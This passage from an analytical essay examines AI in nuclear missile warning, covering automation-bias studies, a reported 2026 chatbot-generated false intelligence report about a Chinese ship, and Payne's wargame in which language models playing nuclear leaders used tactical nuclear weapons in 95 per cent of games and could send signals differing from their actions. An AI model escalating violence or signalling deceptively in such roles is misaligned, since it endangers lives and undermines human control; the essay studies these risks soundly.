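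AI could also have made some of these alarms easier to catch. A program that compared NORAD's output with the raw sensor data could have reported the mismatch within seconds. After June 1980, NORAD added simple software of this kind to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. The usefulness of such a program depends on whether it shows the officer the disagreement between sources or only its own conclusion.

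### The Patriot shootdowns

The officers who assessed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and could phone each other. The American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles in Iraq in 2003 often had less time and fewer people to ask. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre and Depp note in War on the Rocks that humans were in the loop both times but didn't fully understand the automated system and were not effectively in control of it.

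On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found, in its published summary of the inquiry, that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to identify false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, which removed the one check that should have shown the classification was wrong. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

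The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the crews had learned to trust its software. This might have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but the campaign had only nine missile attacks, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a small error rate would produce dangerous mistakes.

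Patriot crews had a job similar to missile warning. They had a minute or so to decide whether to believe a computer's classification. But they could fire on their own authority, and they thought the missile might be aimed at them. A crew at Buckley can't fire anything and passes its report to other people. The shootdowns are therefore strong evidence that a human in the loop can fail under time pressure, but weaker evidence of how often a whole warning chain would fail.

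People can also fail by trusting the machine too little. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that members of the crew had reported the aircraft as descending towards them, even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In missile warning, this could turn a software error into a missed attack. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's mistaken advice despite evidence against it, which could turn a software error into a false attack warning.

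In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simple simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Half the students also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

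Professional pilots also acted on a false alarm in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998). The message reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. They had said beforehand that a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

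Shutting down an engine may have been sensible, though, since an airliner can fly without one and a real fire could destroy it. SAC's decision to start bomber engines in June 1980 was similar, because it had little downside and was easy to reverse. The pilot study therefore suggests that officers would take precautions on a doubtful warning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a president would fire missiles on one. The false memories are more troubling, because a warning officer might sincerely report that sensors had confirmed an attack when none had.

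Newer studies have found similar behaviour with AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent. Reading mammograms is closer to missile warning than flying is, since radiologists and warning operators both look for something rare and dangerous in noisy images.

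Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel higher. In a simulation, people decided whether targets were enemies to attack or civilians to spare, and then a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision more than half the time. Nobody's life was at risk, but the result counts against the idea that people automatically become sceptical when a decision involves killing.

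The largest study in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make some officers trust AI more.

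These participants were members of the public, so their responses can't show how a trained warning crew would behave. But Horowitz similarly suggests that a "future Petrov" in missile warning might hand over judgement to a trusted system and be less likely to suspect an error.

### Can training and design reduce the bias?

The simplest remedy is to put two people on the task, as Buckley does. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the computer missed and to follow its wrong advice. A second operator watching the same screen may therefore add little protection against convincing software errors. Buckley's operators are far more experienced than the participants were, but the result suggests that the second person should look at different data.

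In the same experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is encouraging for false alarms, because following a wrong warning is an error of commission. The training offers less protection against a filter that discards data on a real missile without alerting operators.

Letting people experience failures seems to help too. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 participants diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant using an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Skitka and colleagues found in another experiment that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A warning officer is accountable, but perhaps mostly for being late. Petrov knew that every second of delay left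 his leaders less time.

Design can also help by showing operators when to doubt a system. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Such displays help only if the stated confidence is accurate, and the 99.9 per cent confidence stated at Thule was inaccurate.

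Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that measures such as asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI more than explaining its advice did. The participants liked the most effective designs least. Missile warning crews have another reason to dislike them, because forming an independent judgement takes time.

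NORAD and SAC had already adopted something similar after June 1980. Until then, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer would usually compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This probably did more than a general instruction to be sceptical, because the officer knew exactly what to check and had a separate source to check it against. Scharre and Depp ask whether operators of future AI systems should see the underlying data or only the algorithm's conclusion. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a strong argument for showing them the data.

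Training has a limit, however. Scharre and Depp think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine work for hours and then suddenly recognise its one failure. Crews who handle thousands of tracks a month get regular practice at judging tracks but almost none at judging whether the country is under attack.

### From the laboratory to nuclear warning

None of these experiments put missile warning officers in front of an AI warning system, and their results could be misleading in either direction.

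Real officers have much stronger reasons for doubt than students do. They know that a nuclear attack without any political warning is very unlikely, and that being wrong could kill millions of people. They can also call other command posts. Too many false alarms make operators even more sceptical. In a 1958 test of the radar line across the Arctic, one type of radar gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

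On the other hand, experimenters have to make their machines fail fairly often, or they would have nothing to measure. A good warning system might go for years without a false attack warning, which gives its operators far more reason to trust it. The earlier example with Bayes' rule showed that much of that extra trust would be justified. But an officer who correctly believes that the system is nearly always right may still check too little when it is wrong. A crisis makes it even harder to doubt a warning. Sagan, who applied normal accident theory to American nuclear forces, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if relations with Moscow had been tenser or if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

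That every known alarm ended safely is less reassuring than it seems. If each of the five alarms had carried a one in ten chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance that all five ended peacefully. The sample is also biased, since a false alarm that led to a full nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. It is incomplete too, because according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD kept no records before June 1980 of incidents in which computers or communications equipment sent false information, which it estimated happened two or three times a year. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them was disturbing.

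A useful way to compare past false alarms is to count the checks that remained when someone caught them. In November 1979, satellite and radar data contradicted the display within a minute, before anyone had convened the conference that would have included the president, which left a comfortable margin. In 1983, the first check was a single officer who thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false.

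Better evidence would come from showing real crews a convincing false attack, with and without AI, and recording how long they took to reject it. In an exercise at a separate site, the crews would know the attack was not real, so they would be calmer than on duty. Testing them without their knowledge would mean putting a simulated attack on a live warning display, as happened by accident in November 1979.

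## Where does sorting sensor data end and interpreting it begin?

Officers can check a track against the sensor that produced it, but they have much less to check against when software also interprets the track. Most of the favourable judgements about AI in missile warning concerned narrow filters, which perform one task on one kind of data. Militaries now also use, or want to buy, software that combines many sources and describes the situation in words.

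### "Fueling" and "preparing to launch"

In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp imagine a military that trains an algorithm to detect signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. When the algorithm finds them, the screen could display either "fueling" or "preparing to launch", based on the same image and analysis. Scharre and Depp consider "fueling" the more accurate description of what the software has detected, and think it might prompt an analyst to look for more information. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion that could be right or wrong depending on the context.

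"Preparing to launch" is a conclusion because it depends on facts that are not in the image. A satellite picture can show a tanker truck connected by a hose to a missile, but not whether the crew has orders to fire the missile or to practise and then drain the tank. The picture would look the same either way, and "fueling" would still be true, but "preparing to launch" might not be.

Suppose a country fuels missiles 50 times a year, 45 times for drills and five times for test launches, and that software reporting "fuelling" is right 95 per cent of the time. If the software reported "preparing to launch" instead, it would be right less than 10 per cent of the time, because only one fuelling in ten precedes a launch. A screen showing "95%" next to "preparing to launch" would be using the figure for detecting fuelling, which greatly overstates the reliability of the launch warning. A message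 that the country was preparing to attack would be wrong every time, since all five launches were tests.

The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because sorting also involves some inference. A truck labelled as "fueling" might contain water, and recognising a missile means inferring it from a moving patch of heat. But a closer image could settle what the truck is doing, and a missile's type and destination don't depend on why someone fired it. Judging whether a launch is an attack requires interpreting the intent behind it. In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles, but the launch was not an attack.

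Somebody still has to draw conclusions from the detections. A president with a few minutes to decide can't do much with a list of tanker trucks, and a nervous officer who reads "fuelling" may still think "launch". Software could add context that someone can check, without giving a verdict, for instance by noting that 45 of the last 50 fuellings were drills.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes what happened when a wrong conclusion was taken for an established fact in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran.

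According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells the CNN story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

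The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN on how far the preparations went. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely just before the operation, which was called off after they found that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

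This account comes entirely from four unnamed sources. CNN couldn't find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was carrying. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot misread an item on the manifest or read it correctly and guessed wrongly what it was for. It could have done the second because many parts that are useful in a nuclear weapons programme also have civilian uses. One source called the report "entirely false", which fits a misreading better but doesn't rule out a wrong guess.

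Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that an analyst discovered the problem, while CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's report. The difference matters because a system that relies on analysts to catch their own mistakes is weaker than one in which the people who read their reports catch them.

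The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A few days later three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The senators relied on public reports, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), so their letter doesn't independently confirm the incident. No official finding appears to have been published so far.

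*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, includes a reaction from Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said that AI's advantages to a military become risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

### Which checks failed

If CNN's account is right, the error got past several safeguards that a missile warning system also relies on.

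The analyst was a human in the loop, and was probably the person best placed to notice the mistake because they had seen the information about the manifest. Nobody has reported whether the analyst compared the chatbot's answer with that information.

Using several sources didn't help either, because the chatbot merged the manifest, the open sources and the intercepted signals into one answer. They could have served as checks on each other if someone had asked what each showed separately. A reader who knew the report drew on three kinds of source might have taken this for confirmation, although perhaps none of them mentioned nuclear components. Dual phenomenology has the same weakness if software merges the satellite and radar data before officers see them.

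The format then made the claim look more reliable than it was. Military decision-makers are used to trusting a standard intelligence report, as Ynet points out, partly because writing one normally requires a person to weigh the evidence. AI can produce the same document without anyone doing so. Officials discovered only later that the analyst had used AI, which suggests that the report didn't say so, or at least not prominently. CNN's account doesn't mention anyone else reviewing the report before it went out, and if someone did, they missed the error.

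Officials caught the mistake by going back to the material behind the report. No one has explained what prompted them to do this. Perhaps the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship made someone cautious, in which case the same mistake about a less sensitive target might have gone through. The only remaining check was probably the boarding party opening the cargo, and by then the United States would already have used force. By this measure, the margin for catching the error was narrower than in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983, though the planned action was far less destructive.

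The officials also had time, because a cargo ship moves slowly and planners can usually postpone a boarding by a few hours without much harm. Officers who receive a missile warning can't spend hours rereading intelligence, so they need the original data in front of them from the start.

It is less clear that AI was essential to the mistake. The United States made a similar one without a chatbot in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. That dispute did not lead to war, which is a reason for caution about one unnamed source's claim that the 2026 report "almost started a war". In 2026, AI may have allowed one analyst to turn a guess into a finished report without needing colleagues who might have questioned it.

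The incident is relevant because officers judging a missile warning also read intelligence reports. A false report about a rival's preparations could therefore influence how they read a real track, even if the warning system itself contained no AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". Officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. The incident involved no missile, radar or track filter, and it isn't evidence that such filters are dangerous.

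### What investigators have established about Minab

Many people have also blamed AI for the deaths at a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An American Tomahawk missile hit the school on the first day of the war, in February 2026, and killed more than 165 people, most of them pupils.

A preliminary military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence, according to an NPR broadcast whose transcript appears in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The broadcast also noted that nobody had confirmed what part AI played. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's model Claude, to help find and choose targets, but that doesn't prove the system selected the school. The military missed a note identifying one target as a school, according to the headline of The Decoder's *The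 US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The three senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, but IANS says their material does not independently establish this.

Blaming old data has provisional official support, but blaming AI has none yet. An old record can mislead a person with a paper map as easily as it can mislead an AI system. Shanahan, the retired general who urges caution about AI in nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

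Outdated data are a bigger danger for software that interprets than for software that filters. A track filter mainly needs data on how missiles and sun glint appear to its sensor. Software that explains activity at a site also needs information on what the site is, which unit is there and what that unit normally does, all of which can change without anyone updating the database.

### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

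In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was looking for software that would both sort data and interpret it. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request, open until 24 September, DIU asked companies for AI tools that turn scattered data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. This is only a request, and DIU doesn't mention nuclear forces in it or say that the software would join the missile warning chain.

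DIU wants such a tool because information about these threats is spread across many sources and existing software is poor at telling closely spaced objects apart. The new software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. It would detect and classify objects, as a filter does, but would also attribute events to "specific threat actors" and find patterns that predict how a threat will behave.

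The SBIRS filter described earlier makes a useful comparison.

| | SBIRS track filter | Engine that DIU wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tracks from infrared satellites | Many kinds of sensor, plus maps and intelligence reports |
| Question | Is this track a real missile? | What is happening, who is responsible, and what might they do next? |
| Right answers to test against | An archive of tracks that people have identified as real or false | Available for many objects, but rarely for an adversary's plans |
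| Changes after testing | Developers retrain it when new missiles or sensors appear | Its models of weapons update continuously, and DIU favours automated retraining |
| Who or what receives the output | The warning crew | Operators and other software |
| If it fails | The older processing software is still there | Depends on whether operators keep their separate tools |

Intelligence reports are perhaps the most important difference in the data. A sensor feed contains measurements, whereas a report already contains conclusions drawn by a person or a chatbot. If the false report about the Chinese ship had gone into such an engine, the engine could have combined it with accurate radar data and produced a picture in which both looked equally reliable.

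New data must be displayed or ready to query within five seconds of arriving, and DIU would prefer two. The limit applies only to the software, so people can still take longer to think. It isn't reckless in itself, and in November 1979 faster access to the sensor data would only have helped. But it leaves no time for anyone to review a conclusion before it appears, so any review has to happen while people are already looking at it.

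The volume of data could also surge. DIU expects 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. A burst would probably come when a great deal was happening at once, making the output hardest for people to check at the time when checking was most important.

DIU wants every alert to carry a confidence score. Engineers can test the scores for claims such as "this object is a missile" by checking that about nine in ten of the objects scored at 90 per cent really were missiles. They can't do this for claims about a rival's intentions, because there are too few cases. Suppose an engine assigns 90 per cent confidence to its judgement in each of ten crises and is right in nine. That matches its stated confidence, but an engine that was right only 70 per cent of the time would do at least that well about 15 per cent of the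 time. Even ten well-documented nuclear crises are unlikely to be available for such a test.

DIU also wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. Good software may sometimes be able to provide them. When it can't, the useful output is a low confidence score, but a company that wants to win the contract has some reason to avoid giving one.

**Provenance** is a record of where each piece of information came from, and it is probably the most valuable safeguard on DIU's list. It could show, for example, that two alarming reports came from the same satellite image, so that nobody counted one observation as two. How well it works depends on how far back the record goes. For the Chinese ship, a label naming Special Operations Command as the source would have been accurate but unhelpful. A link to the manifest, with a note that a chatbot had interpreted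 it, might have let the first sceptical reader find the error.

DIU also asks for transparent reasoning, but wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". These two aims are compatible if a pattern is hard to find but easy to verify, such as two objects making the same unusual manoeuvre months apart. But an operator can't verify a prediction of what an adversary will do next ahead of time, even if they follow the reasoning behind it.

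The engine would produce pictures for people and also feed data directly to other software, to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Its alerts would have to work whether an analyst acts on each one, a person only supervises, or the process runs automatically. A commander could then change the degree of human control by changing a setting, without anyone having to design or buy a new system. DIU doesn't say what the automated processes would do. Pointing another sensor at a suspicious object would be easy to reverse and would often help expose a false alarm. Raising a force's alert level would be much more dangerous, because a rival might see it and respond.

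The Defense Innovation Unit's request contains figures for speed and volume but none for accuracy. Companies must supply documentation so that the government can evaluate their algorithms and data. They don't have to show that their software is more accurate than existing systems, though such evidence would count in their favour. The lack of an accuracy requirement may simply reflect how early the project is, since the unit plans to send more details to the companies it selects.

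The low-risk judgement about filters therefore applies to only part of this engine. It is reasonable for separating objects that fly close together, because the results can be tested against right answers. It doesn't cover attributing events to an actor or predicting behaviour, because these come close to inferring intent, one of the riskier uses in the earlier table. A buyer could keep these functions apart, for instance by having the engine send detections to other software automatically but show its conclusions only to people, alongside the underlying data.

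### Language models as leaders

Experiments with language models in simulated crises may not show how they would interpret a real one. The best known is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states.

The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included random accidents, which could make an action more escalatory than the one the model had chosen.

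At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones, meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions about nuclear weapons. They are weak evidence about how models would process warning data, because Payne's models were choosing actions in a contest they could win or lose, whereas a model that summarises warning data has to describe evidence correctly. How aggressively a model plays a leader may not predict how accurately it does this. One that plays a peaceful leader might still report that a missile crew is about to launch when the crew is only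 fuelling. Payne's models also received written accounts of their opponents' moves, so they did not have to interpret faint tracks or ambiguous images.

The predictions are the part of the experiment closest to interpreting intelligence. Payne could compare each one with what the opponent then did, which usually isn't possible with a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions. But the opponent was another language model, and skill at predicting a model may not carry over to predicting a government.

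A more relevant experiment would give models real intelligence files on past military exercises, with the names and dates changed, and count how often they wrongly wrote that an attack was coming. Analysts could work through the same files for comparison. Researchers could also test whether a model makes this mistake less often when told to report only what the sensors detected. Militaries have plenty of files on exercises that were not followed by an attack, so the experiment would give a fair estimate of false attack warnings. It would be much less useful for estimating missed attacks, since there are no files on a real nuclear attack between nuclear-armed states.

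## Does faster processing give leaders more time, and how do rivals react?

Supporters of AI in warning systems, such as Messmer, often say that AI would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz suggests that recognising a launch sooner could restore minutes lost to faster missiles and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

The opposing view is that militaries would use the saved minutes to respond sooner. Horowitz also takes this view seriously, because if AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision, and may adopt launch on warning or let commanders fire without asking first.

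American officials haven't clearly chosen between using AI to gather the facts sooner, so that leaders can think for longer, and using it to reach decisions sooner. In 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", which could mean either. Peter Hays (2026) quotes the statement in *On the Precipice* as a sign of growing momentum.

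### Where the thirty minutes go

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, sets out an unusually detailed schedule in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The schedule assumes that Russia has fired ICBMs and that the president wants to launch American ICBMs before they are hit.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
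| 0–1 | A satellite detects the plume | When the plume becomes visible |
| 1–4 | Warning crews report how confident they are | Software and human checking |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and call advisers | Reaching people |
| 9–10 | Strategic Command's commander explains the threat and the options | Talking and listening |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president |
| 17–20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | Procedure |
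| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and fire | Procedure |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos | A preset firing sequence |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | Flight time |

This gives the president about seven minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows "at best 2-3 minutes", while Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* quotes a limit of twelve. The estimates probably differ in how long they allow for the steps before and after the president's decision.

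The time needed to launch is less disputed. According to a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, described by the National Security Archive (2019), American ICBMs would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That fits Blair's schedule, in which the first missiles leave their silos five minutes after the decision. Decades of faster computers seem to have made little difference to the launch time.

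AI that processes sensor data could save time mainly in the crews' three-minute step. If it did all their work instantly, it would save three of the thirty minutes. The president would have ten minutes instead of seven, and on Lewis's estimate the time to think would at least double. That is the best case, because the crews spend some of those three minutes looking for false alarms. Halving the step would save a minute and a half. The Defense Innovation Unit's five-second limit would cut a few more seconds from data processing, but that hardly matters when the next step takes officers five minutes.

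The extra time would also come before the warning is confirmed. In Blair's schedule, ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. The missiles' height and the curve of the Earth determine when a radar can detect them, so better satellite software can't make that happen sooner. If confirmation comes at minute 15, the president has two minutes left with or without AI. The minutes saved would help leaders gather advisers and consider options more than they would help them find out whether the attack is real.

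People cause much of the remaining delay. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found that most of the people likely to advise a president had little experience of the process. Their study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, which Congress requested, included better preparation for advisers among its main recommendations. They also noted that the most urgent briefings would probably take place by voice or video call, and that the Pentagon was developing a visual aid. Such an aid could save time without changing how anyone processes warning data, although its design could also influence the decision.

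Some procedural steps are slow for good reason, such as checking who sent an order and whether it is genuine. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

The deadline at minute 17 applies only if the president wants to launch the ICBMs before they are hit. American submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off when warned. In Blair's schedule, submarines start firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of launch on warning because it helps deter an attack on the silos. They note that several administrations have also kept the option, but with a policy of not relying on it.

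Brown and Lewis would go further and have the president tell the military to plan for retaliation days after an attack. This would mean accepting the loss of many ICBMs, but it would give the president far more time than any software could.

### A missile from a submarine

A missile's flight time depends mostly on distance. On the path that needs the least energy, the standard equations of orbital motion give about 32 minutes for 10,000 kilometres, 15 minutes for 3,000 and 12 minutes for 2,000. The time the missile takes to accelerate after launch adds a little to each.

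In Blair's schedule, ten minutes pass before the president starts deliberating, and another five pass between the decision and the first launch. If a submarine fires at missile silos 3,000 kilometres away, those two periods take up all 15 minutes available, leaving the president no time to deliberate. At best, AI would give the president three minutes to do so.

If the submarine is 2,000 kilometres from Washington, its missile lands two minutes after the briefing ends. Saving three minutes would leave five, but the Pentagon needs three of those to authenticate and send an order. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the country's leaders the most worrying threat for decision time. Even a small saving could then determine whether the president can decide at all, but it could also encourage a president to launch missiles based on a single satellite report.

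A submarine could shorten the flight further by firing its missile on a lower, flatter path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that American and former Soviet submarine missiles could do this, with flights lasting about as long as it takes to launch an ICBM. In an earlier assessment, the CIA (1982) judged that Soviet missiles would need extensive modification or redesign, and found no sign that Moscow was working on it. If such an attack is possible, AI would do little to make launch on warning workable, because the missile would arrive before people could finish the remaining steps.

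Newer weapons may also cancel out any time AI saves. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have left people less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War. Chambers and colleagues similarly expected manoeuvring weapons to reduce warning time.

### How a country might spend the minutes

Faster software can make launch on warning possible for a country that was previously too slow. Suppose a country gets 15 minutes' warning from its radars and needs 16 to assess an attack and launch. It can't launch on warning, so its leaders have to plan on surviving the first strike. If software saves three minutes, they can launch on warning with two minutes to think. They have more time than before, but a false alarm could now lead them to start a nuclear war.

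Whether rivals adopt the new posture depends partly on how vulnerable they feel. According to a 1968 history from the US Strategic Air Command, which the National Security Archive published in part, firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might stop American ICBMs from launching. Launch-on-warning options became part of the official US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A rival that fears for its missiles today might reason the same way.

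Spotting preparations for an attack could give leaders much more time than processing launch data faster. Chambers and colleagues recommend improving such warning, which could allow discussions to start hours or days before a launch. AI could help by watching a rival's bases, roads and ports around the clock. But the same surveillance could also help find the forces the rival relies on to retaliate.

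### Finding what a rival has hidden

Horowitz describes how tools such as software that counts trucks in satellite images could help track missile launchers and submarines, though they can look harmless to the country that owns them. Drones could follow mobile launchers while algorithms combined their video with other intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research project, aimed to build datasets about the ocean and train software to track better than people can.

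NTI (2025), a study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities of AI and related technologies, and new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces among the risks. The same data can contribute to both. For example, an image of launchers leaving a garrison gives early warning to the side that collects it, but may give the launchers' owner reason to fear an attack.

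Chambers and colleagues describe how this could increase the pressure to strike. If American leaders learned that North Korea was about to move its launchers out of garrison, they might see a brief chance to hit them before they dispersed. The researchers also give the case for having this ability, which is that a rival may be less willing to escalate if it expects to lose its missiles.

The earlier example of North and South shows what the rival could lose. Once South had hidden its 50 mobile missiles, it could count on keeping 60 after a surprise attack. If North could find and destroy half of the hidden missiles, South would have only 35 left, and North's threshold for striking first would fall from 60 per cent to 35 per cent.

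South's leaders could respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or preparing to launch on warning, which may be the quickest and cheapest option. North's surveillance could therefore raise the risk of a mistaken launch by South, even if North's software never makes an error.

States have reason to worry about losing their ability to retaliate even if nobody plans to attack them. According to an 80,000 Hours interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, fear of retaliation also makes it hard for countries to impose their political wishes on nuclear-armed rivals. A state that lost this ability could become easier to bully.

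### Why finding a launcher isn't enough

Horowitz doubts that better tracking would make a first strike attractive. An attacker would have to find every launcher across a large country at the same time, send their positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. The defender would meanwhile be trying to hide them.

Destroying a mobile launcher can take many more warheads if it moves during the missile's flight. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres. During an ICBM's 30-minute flight, the launcher could get 20 kilometres away in any direction. North would have to cover an area (20/5)², or 16, times as large as one warhead can destroy. Against South's 50 launchers, it would need at least 800 warheads.

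If North instead used submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight, each launcher could travel only eight kilometres. The area it could reach would be (8/5)², or about 2.6, times what one warhead can destroy, so three warheads per launcher, or 150 in total, might be enough. Roads would limit where the launchers could go, while decoys and tunnels would make them harder to find. If North could track the launchers throughout the attack and redirect its weapons in flight, it might need only one warhead for each. Horowitz thinks this approach would depend heavily on uncertain technologies.

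Submarines are harder still, because an underwater drone would have to run quietly for long periods with little room for batteries, and it can't easily send data through water. Horowitz thinks even watching British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

Horowitz acknowledges that the danger would grow if these technologies improved faster than most experts assume, as AI already has in some areas. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to conduct mathematical research, which it was already doing by 2026. But better algorithms don't remove the physical limits on batteries and underwater communication. His argument is therefore stronger for submarines than for mobile launchers, where drones, data links and fast weapons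 already exist and the main difficulty is making them work together.

The rival's beliefs also matter. Horowitz notes that perceptions of fast weapons influence states more than the reality does, and the same is probably true of tracking. A government that can't tell how well its rival's software works may assume the worst and adopt launch on warning, even if its own launchers are safe.

### Do confident states take fewer risks?

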